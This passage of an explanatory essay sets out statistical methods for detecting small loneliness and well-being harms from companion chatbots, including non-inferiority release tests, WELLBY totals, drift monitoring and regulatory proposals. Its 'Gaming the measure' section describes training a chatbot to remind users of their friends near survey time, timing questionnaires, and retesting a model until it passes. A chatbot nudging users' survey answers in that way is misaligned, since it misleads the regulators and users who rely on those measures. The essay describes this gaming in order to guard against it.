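| | No chatbot | Everyone worsens by 0.05 SD | 5% worsen by 1 SD |
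|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Change at the 10th percentile | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Change at the median | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Change at the 90th percentile | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Change at the 99th percentile | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| SD of the scores | 1 | 1 | 1.023 |
| Share above the 10% cutoff | 10% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Share above the 0.15% cutoff | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.27% |

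The uneven change puts about 12 more people per 10,000 above the strictest cutoff, compared with three more for the even change. Each user in the second population has lost almost nothing, while one in 20 in the third has lost a great deal.

### Telling an even change from an uneven one

The changes at each percentile are called quantile effects. Researchers calculate them by comparing, for instance, the 90th percentile of the chatbot arm with the 90th percentile of the comparison arm. If the effects grow towards the unhealthy end, the change is probably uneven. But a quantile effect describes the distribution, not the people at that point in it. In the last column the 90th percentile rises by 0.08 SD, although nobody in that population changed by that amount.

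Researchers can also compare the spread of scores. If $Y_0$ is a person's score without the chatbot and $T$ is the chatbot's effect on that person, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_0+T) = \operatorname{Var}(Y_0) + \operatorname{Var}(T) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_0,T)$$

When everyone changes equally, the last two terms are zero and the spread stays the same. When 5% change by 1 SD, $\operatorname{Var}(T)$ is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, which raises the SD by 2.3% if the covariance is zero. But if the 5% had started out about half an SD better off than average, the negative covariance would offset this increase, and the spread would hardly change even though the effect was very uneven.

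Both methods need large samples. Detecting the average change of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per arm. Detecting the 2.3% increase in spread takes about 14,600, and detecting that the 90th percentile moved further than the 10th takes about 26,000. A floor effect would raise these numbers.

Comparing subgroups can reveal who is affected, provided researchers name the subgroups in advance. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people by starting loneliness, remote working, gender, age and whether they had a partner. Five independent comparisons carry a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so an isolated difference is weak evidence. Subgroup comparisons are also less precise. With 6,000 people in each arm, the French trial could detect an overall effect of about 0.05 SD, but the smallest difference it could detect between the effects on two equal halves of the sample was about 0.10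 SD.

An average can hide differences between people. In the abstention trial, Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.099 SD on average, with a further reduction of 0.109 SD for each unit of account age. If that unit is one SD, people with accounts one SD older than average became 0.21 SD less lonely, while those with accounts one SD newer than average didn't benefit. The estimate is imprecise, and account age may be a proxy for something else.

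Comparing subgroups won't identify susceptible people if they are spread evenly across those subgroups. To find them, researchers would have to give each person a chatbot and take it away several times, in random order. That might work for mood or sleep, but a friendship that lapses while someone has the chatbot won't necessarily resume when it's taken away.

### Do chatbots help the connected and harm the isolated?

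Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan theorize in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (September 2026) that isolated people are more susceptible to harm from companion chatbots. They argue that people with strong social ties use companions as a supplement, perhaps to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute and may gradually lose social skills for lack of practice. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Loneliness Divide*, describes the paper as a framework for existing evidence, not a new experiment.

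The idea has a precedent in research on the early internet. As SmarterArticles recounts, a team led by psychologist Robert Kraut reported in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. A follow-up found that these effects had largely disappeared. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less.

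For chatbots, most of the support is correlational. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among Character.AI users with small social networks. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly concludes that benefits can reverse in heavy, emotionally dependent users who lack human support. Such people may have been getting worse regardless of their chatbot use.

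*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), however, cites studies in which people with small social networks or high social anxiety reported the most relief from isolation. Both sets of findings could be right if isolated people get the most comfort from a conversation but lose the most over a year, though no study has followed enough of them to show this.

The theory matters for totals because it allows average loneliness to rise even when most users benefit. Suppose the loneliest fifth of users become 0.45 SD lonelier and the other four-fifths become 0.05 SD less lonely. Average loneliness still rises by 0.05 SD (0.2 × 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.05). This pattern would be easy to detect because it would move the loneliest people further from everyone else and widen the spread of loneliness scores by about 15%. A trial with around 400 people per arm could detect that, and the French trial had 15 times as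 many. A milder version, or one in which isolated people don't feel especially lonely at the start, would be much harder to detect.

### A total in well-being years

Economists have a unit for adding up changes in life satisfaction. A WELLBY, or well-being year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The total change is

$$W = N \times d \times SD \times t$$

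where $N$ is the number of people, $d$ the effect in SDs, and $t$ the duration in years. If ten million users lose 0.05 SD for a month and the SD is 2 points, the cost is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 83{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs}$$

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table varies the size and duration of the effect and keeps the other two fixed.

| Effect on life satisfaction | One week | One month | One year |
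|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 SD | 3,800 | 17,000 | 200,000 |
| −0.05 SD | 19,000 | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| −0.10 SD | 38,000 | 167,000 | 2,000,000 |

The largest total is more than 500 times the smallest, and duration accounts for more of that range than effect size does. The trials provide little evidence about duration. The French researchers measured life satisfaction only at the beginning and end of 28 days, so a loss of 0.05 SD at the end could have been present since the first week or built up gradually. If it grew steadily from zero, the loss over the month would total about 42,000 WELLBYs. If it then halved every month after the trial, it would add another 120,000.

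Benefits have to be subtracted from the total harm only if the effect estimate leaves them out. A trial that compares chatbot users with non-users on life satisfaction already gives a net figure for the people in it, so subtracting their benefits again would count them twice. The correction is needed when a group that the trial missed responds differently. Suppose that one million of the ten million users are housebound and gain 0.20 SD for the month, while the other nine million lose 0.05 SD. The loss is 75,000 WELLBYs, the gain is 33,000, and the net loss is 42,000. If the housebound users gained 0.45 SD, the gain would equal the loss.

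The relief people feel after a single conversation is harder to include, because an hour of comfort may hardly change how they answer a question about their life as a whole. Asking users how much they would pay for that hour doesn't solve the problem, because people can value a product that makes them worse off. Fréget and colleagues asked participants how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI for a week, and noted in their plan that this sum might rise even if well-being did not.

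Deaths could outweigh everything else in the calculation. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said, unprompted, that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. If preventing a death adds 50 years of life at 6 points, and a score of zero is equivalent to being dead, each prevented death is worth 300 WELLBYs. About 280 prevented deaths would then offset the loss of 83,000 WELLBYs, while 280 deaths caused by chatbots would double it. We don't know how many deaths chatbots prevent or cause, which is a good reason to report deaths separately.

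The total also omits harm to people who don't use the chatbot. When Ruth, the invented user, stays in, her friends lose an evening with her. A trial that randomises individuals can't measure that loss, and if some of those friends are in the comparison group, the trial will understate the chatbot's harm.

Adding points across people also involves a moral judgement. In WELLBYs, ten million people losing a tenth of a point for a month counts the same as about 83,000 people losing a whole point for a year. A fall from 3 to 2 also counts the same as a fall from 9 to 8. Someone who thinks losses to unhappy people matter more should give those losses extra weight. On that view, an unweighted total will understate the harm if isolated users bear most of it.

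### How small is too small?

Medical researchers often judge an effect against the minimal important difference, the smallest change in score that patients would notice and care about. They can estimate it by asking patients how much better or worse they feel, then averaging the score changes of those who answer "a little worse". They can also use a rule of thumb that sets it at half a standard deviation (SD). Under that rule, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of the minimal important difference.

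But the minimal important difference applies to changes in individuals, so comparing it with a difference between averages is a mistake. Nobody crossed the half-SD line in the example where everyone worsened by 0.05 SD, but 500,000 out of ten million users crossed it in the example where 5% worsened by a full SD. Asking people whether they have changed also works poorly for slow drift, since Ruth can't easily compare this January with the last one.

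The smallest effect size of interest is a better standard for an average. It is the smallest effect that would change what someone decides to do, and researchers should choose it before seeing the data. They can then run an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. In the usual version, the effect counts as negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest effect of interest. If the true effect is zero, the number of people per arm needed for an 80% chance of passing is

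$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

That is about 1,710 for a $\Delta$ of 0.10 SD, 6,850 for 0.05 SD and 42,800 for 0.02 SD.

The choice of $\Delta$ can determine whether an effect counts as negligible. In the month-long UK experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI changed emotional health by −0.02 SD, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.05. Because the interval extends to −0.09, researchers could call the effect negligible if they had set $\Delta$ at 0.10, but not at 0.05. An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible. With 6,000 people per arm, an estimated harm of 0.04 SD would have a 90% interval of about 0.01 to 0.07 SD, which excludes both zero and 0.10.

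### The same argument about social media

Researchers have had the same dispute about teenagers and screens. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with well-being, and wearing glasses was more so. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that averaging all kinds of screen use hid a stronger link between social media and poor mental health in girls, and that the percentage of variation explained is a misleading measure of practical importance.

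In a study of British civil servants cited in Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor guide to which individuals will. By the same measure, a chatbot effect of 0.05 SD in a trial with equal-sized arms would explain about 0.06% of the variation in life satisfaction, but we can't tell from that percentage alone whether the effect is worth preventing.

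In Marmot's example, smoking multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer many times over, but it explains little of the variation in who gets the disease because the disease is rare. The example therefore doesn't show that small effects are important. No comparably large effect of chatbots on loneliness has emerged.

Experiments on social media have found small average effects. In a large trial around the 2020 US election, researchers asked some people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who left for one week. The longer break improved emotional state by about 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram. These effects are about the size of the one in the WELLBY example, and people on both sides of the argument could cite them.

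### Bias multiplied by ten million

The sceptics' strongest argument is that effects this small may not exist. A trial would find a drop of a tenth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale if one participant in ten rated their life satisfaction a point lower because they had heard that AI is bad for people. Dropout could produce a similar result. If the 5% of the chatbot arm who seemed happiest, averaging 1 SD above the rest, stopped answering surveys, the arm's average would fall by about 0.05 SD. Multiplying either error by ten million users would produce a false estimate of 83,000 lost WELLBYs.

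If an estimate is biased, a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number, so the false result looks more certain. The problem is worse in surveys without random assignment, because almost everything about people's lives is slightly correlated with everything else. Paul Meehl, who devised the tests for hidden categories, called this the "crud factor".

The agreement between the French trial and the American abstention trial is only partly reassuring. The trials used different tasks in different countries, so few ordinary flaws would affect both. But a widespread belief that AI is isolating would make AI look harmful in both trials.

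Dismissing every effect small enough to be bias can also hide real harm. Rose described a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate in which the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Anyone who dismissed small harms would have passed the drug. For products with hundreds of millions of users, it is sensible to measure the bias rather than assume that it is zero or that it explains everything.

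Researchers could check whether mood or expectations affect people's answers by including a question whose true answer a chatbot can't change. The French questionnaire offers one, because the analysis plan adjusts for how many friends people had at fifteen. Asking again after 28 days would show whether people in the chatbot arm remembered fewer friends than they had reported at the start. If their answers fell by 0.05 SD more than the comparison arm's, low spirits or expectations were affecting their answers, and a similar fall in life satisfaction would be poor evidence of harm.

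## Setting limits for action on a continuous measure

A company has to either release an update or hold it back, even though loneliness may have no point at which harm begins. Someone therefore has to set a limit on how much lonelier an update can make people, because even an unbiased estimate of that effect isn't enough to decide whether to release it.

A threshold for action depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and should move when those consequences change. This differs from a diagnostic cutoff such as 10 on the PHQ-9, which was chosen without regard to the consequences of treating or not treating someone.

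### Weighing two mistakes

A company can hold back a harmless update (a false alarm) or release a harmful one (a miss). Let $F$ be the cost of the false alarm, $M$ the cost of the miss, and $p$ the probability that the update is harmful. Holding the update back costs $(1-p)F$ on average and releasing it costs $pM$, so holding it back is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose an update would reach ten million users and, if harmful, would lower their life satisfaction by 0.05 SD for a month before the company noticed and reversed it. A harmful update would then cause a loss of about 83,000 WELLBYs (well-being years). Suppose also that delaying a harmless update would deprive users of improvements worth 10,000 WELLBYs. The company should then hold the update back if the probability of harm exceeds 10,000/93,000, or about 11%.

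If the company would take a year to notice the harm, a miss would lose a million WELLBYs and the threshold would fall to 1%. An update with a 5% chance of being harmful should therefore go out in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same.

This rule treats harm as either present or absent, which is itself a cutoff. If losses rise in proportion to the effect, the company can compare the cost of delay with the expected loss from not delaying. In the one-month example, delay is worthwhile once the expected worsening exceeds 0.006 SD. Few surveys could detect an effect that small, and ordinary bias could easily exceed it, so a practical threshold also has to account for how accurately the effect can be measured.

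People will disagree about how much harm false alarms and misses do. A company might include its own lost revenue when estimating the harm from a false alarm, but leave out its users' loneliness when estimating the harm from a miss. Publishing both estimates would at least let others object.

### A release test for loneliness

An ordinary significance test favours a company that runs a small trial, because the trial will probably miss a small harm and the company can then report no significant effect.

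A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a set amount, called the margin, and the company needs evidence against that assumption. With a margin of 0.05 SD, a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power if the models are equally good, the number of people per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}940$$

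The company randomly assigns users to the old or new model and measures loneliness after, say, four weeks. The difference in loneliness between the two groups has a standard error of 0.020 SD. The upper limit is the estimated difference plus 1.645 standard errors, and the new model passes if that limit is below 0.05 SD. The estimated increase in loneliness therefore has to be below 0.017 SD.

| True change in loneliness (SD) | −0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
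|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new model passes | 97% | 80% | 44% | 26% | 5% |

The 5% is the chance that a harmful update passes. To work out the chance that an update that passed is harmful, the company also needs to know how common harmful updates are. Suppose that one update in five makes people 0.05 SD lonelier and the others have no effect. The probability that an update is harmful is then 1.5% if it passes and 54% if it fails. With a threshold of 11%, the company should release updates that pass and hold back those that fail. With a threshold of 1%, passing isn't enough to justify release.

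Companies already use non-inferiority tests to protect their business. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules at the music service Spotify. A team trying to increase music listening can make podcast listening a "guardrail", meaning that an update must pass a non-inferiority test on it. A chatbot company could use loneliness, sleep, time with other people and life satisfaction as guardrails.

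Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter significance level, because an update is released only if it passes all of them. But each added guardrail also makes a harmless update more likely to be blocked. If four independent tests each had 80% power, a harmless update would pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising each test's power to 95% would increase this to about 81%, but would require about 8,660 people per arm.

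Spotify also tests whether each guardrail has significantly worsened. This matters in large trials, where an update can pass and still be shown to cause harm. With 20,000 people per arm, an estimated increase in loneliness of 0.025 SD would be within the margin but also significantly above zero, so the company would know that the update was probably making people lonelier.

### Who should choose the margin

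The company shouldn't choose the margin alone. Doubling it to 0.10 SD would cut the required sample to about 1,235 people per arm and let models that do more harm pass. A regulator could set the margin after hearing from users, including lonely ones, and publish it before the trial begins. The regulator might want a stricter margin for children, but 0.03 SD would require about 13,700 children per arm.

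Some recent proposals would also put the burden of proof on companies. According to MLex (2026), a report commissioned by the European Commission recommends that providers of digital services demonstrate that their products are safe for minors. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes that makers of companion bots show before launch that their products don't foster excessive use or displace human relationships. No trial can show that displacement is exactly zero, so a regulator applying this standard would need a margin as well.

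A new product has no older version for comparison, so its maker would have to compare users with people who don't have it. Existing products also need that comparison from time to time, because if the old model already makes people lonely, a new model that is just as bad can still pass.

Small losses can also accumulate from one release to the next. If each of ten successive models made people 0.02 SD lonelier than the last, the total would be 0.20 SD, equal to the two points by which Ruth, the invented user, became lonelier in a year. Each of those models would have had a 44% chance of passing. Testing every new model against a fixed older version, as well as against its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

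### Watching for slow drift

Some harm may appear only after release, as friendships lapse or people begin to use the chatbot differently. To detect it, a company could keep a random group of consenting users on an older version. Each month it would send a loneliness questionnaire to 5,000 of them and to 5,000 people using the current version. Winter, holidays and bad news affect both groups, so they would not explain a difference in scores.

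The monthly difference would have a random error of 0.02 SD, so one month's result could easily hide a true difference of that size. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up the evidence:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.01)$$

Here $x_t$ is the difference in loneliness in month $t$, and $S_t$ is the running total. Subtracting 0.01 each month stops small chance differences from building up. Suppose the company investigates when the total exceeds 0.08. If the first four monthly differences are 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, the totals are 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so the company investigates in the fourth month.

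With a fresh sample each month, this chart would give a false alarm about once in 28 years and detect a lasting difference of 0.02 SD after about eight months on average. Testing each month separately with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 months to detect the same difference. But a company can't keep people on an outdated model forever, and the chart would miss any harm that both versions cause.

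An alarm should lead first to an investigation, and then perhaps to a withdrawal. Bernstein wants regulators to be able to recall companion bots, and argues that this power would work mainly by making companies more careful, since most recalls in other industries are voluntary. But withdrawing a companion does more harm than delaying an update, because some users will grieve, as they did when Replika and ChatGPT changed. Under the cost rule, withdrawal therefore needs stronger evidence of harm than delay does, unless leaving the product in use would do correspondingly more harm.

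### A report without a single pass mark

A release test produces one result about one average. Regulators and users need more than that, so a company should publish the results behind it. The table shows an invented report on an update tested on 4,940 adults per arm, a fifth of whom were socially isolated at the start. The company also tested the update on 1,000 minors per arm and counted signs of suicidal planning among a million users per arm.

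| Result | New model compared with old | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average loneliness | +0.01 SD | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Loneliness at the 10th percentile | −0.01 SD | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Loneliness at the median | 0.00 SD | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Loneliness at the 90th percentile | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Share reliably lonelier | +0.5 percentage points | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| Share reliably less lonely | +0.1 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.7 |
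| Average loneliness, isolated adults | +0.09 SD | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Average loneliness, minors | +0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | +40 per million | −50 to 130 |

This update passes the release test because the upper limit for the increase in average loneliness is below 0.05 SD. But isolated adults became lonelier, while everyone else became very slightly less lonely, and the company would have good reason to find out why before releasing the update. The result for minors is inconclusive because their sample was too small to rule out an increase of 0.05 SD.

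The share of people who became reliably lonelier, and the share who became reliably less lonely, are each measured as a difference between the trial's arms, which removes changes due to chance alone. The company should define the isolated group before the trial.

Severe events have their own row so that a small improvement in average loneliness can't cancel out a rise in suicidal planning. OpenAI reported signs of such planning in 0.15% of weekly users. From that baseline, even with a million users per arm, the company could reliably detect only a relative rise of about 10% or more.

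### Gaming the measure

When a product's launch depends on a score, its maker has a reason to improve that score by any available means. Morrin applies this problem, known as Goodhart's law, to the fixed sets of prompts in chatbot safety tests. When developers train a model on those prompts, the test becomes a poorer guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

Well-being questionnaires have similar weaknesses. If a nightly chat makes people 0.5 SD less lonely for an hour, a company could lower average measured loneliness among the new model's users by 0.05 SD, the entire margin, by sending the questionnaire to a tenth of them during that hour. It could also train its chatbot to remind people, in the week of the survey, how many friends they have. An outside organisation could prevent some of this by sending the questionnaires at random times, away from the app, and by including factual questions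 about sleep and meals with other people.

A simpler way to game the limit is to repeat the test until the model passes. A model that makes people 0.05 SD lonelier has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Companies should therefore register every trial in advance and publish the failures.

### Non-response and access to data

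If only 25% of people answer the survey, a company would have to invite nearly 20,000 per arm to get 4,940 answers. The larger danger is that people who don't answer may differ from those who do. If a new model makes 4% of its users 1 SD lonelier and they all delete the app, a survey of current users would miss the resulting 0.04 SD increase in average loneliness. The company therefore has to contact everyone it originally assigned to each model.

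A difference in response rates between the arms of an experiment is a warning sign. Spotify routinely checks whether the two arms of an experiment have the expected sizes. If equal numbers of people in each arm received a questionnaire, and 5,200 answered in one arm but 4,700 in the other, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Researchers can also pay a random sample of non-responders to answer, to find out whether they differ from responders. With 500 non-responders per arm, however, the estimate would be accurate only to within about 0.10 SD, which is enough to detect a large bias but not one as small as the margin.

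Outsiders can't check any of this without data. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia legislative commission, recommends mandatory transparency to build evidence and allow independent public oversight. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require independent audits of certain AI systems. Regulators can also request information themselves, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in September 2025 when it began a study that asked about companies' safety testing, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

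An auditor of a release test would need each person's model assignment, answers, and usage summary, but wouldn't need to read private conversations. Donated transcripts linked to health records would need more protection, and Morrin recommends secure research environments with identities stored separately.

### What regulators and standards bodies propose

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published in September 2026, would require some similar checks for minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch and, except for small firms, monitor them afterwards. The release test and the drift chart apply at these same two stages.

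Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependency. A continuous measure would partly avoid this problem, because a provider could show how much each design changes reliance, loneliness and time with friends without first deciding who is dependent. The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. In the month-long UK experiment by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to most outcomes, but the participants were adults. It is worth measuring separately whether memory matters more to a 10-year-old or a 17-year-old.

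China's rules use fixed triggers. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a pop-up when a user shows signs of dependency, and intervention in cases of extreme distress. The time limit is easy to enforce, but Ruth would never see the reminder if she chatted for an hour every evening. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that providers must also assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. That makes sense under the cost rule, since the same small effect does more total harm in a larger population.

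A professional standard, IEEE 7014.1, makes 29 recommendations for AI that imitates empathy. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* says one of its aims is to design for well-being instead of time on the app. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) says the standard also recommends detecting early signs of dependency. McStay, who chaired the group that wrote the standard, warns against regulating only products sold as companions. In a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, 78% used ChatGPT. Two-thirds thought AI had no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into these relationships. The report format would apply equally well to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and it could test whether the two-thirds are right.

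Most of these proposals regulate a product's design or its response to visible trouble. Bernstein's comes closest to a release test, because it would require companies to produce evidence about excessive use and displaced relationships. A regulator would still have to specify a scale, a comparison group and a margin to turn it into a working rule.

### Keeping fixed alarms for suicide risk

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviews 12 US state laws on companion chatbots, in which crisis protocols are a common theme. Continuous measurement is no reason to drop these protocols. A person planning suicide tonight needs a response within minutes, and a monthly average would come too late to trigger one. Even Morrin considers end-point checks essential for acute dangers.

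Weighing the harm of missed crises against the harm of unnecessary warnings supports a very low threshold for action. If missing a crisis is 1,000 times as harmful as showing someone an unnecessary helpline number, the chatbot should show the number whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds about 0.1%. A company shouldn't be free to raise that threshold because the notices annoy people or because its new model has reduced average loneliness.

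Ending a conversation in response to an alarm may itself do harm, even if the user is in danger. Morrin points out that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends prematurely, and that a sudden disconnection can interrupt a crisis call just as the caller is calming down. A company can show a helpline number on very weak evidence, but it should have evidence that ending conversations helps before it programs a chatbot to end them.
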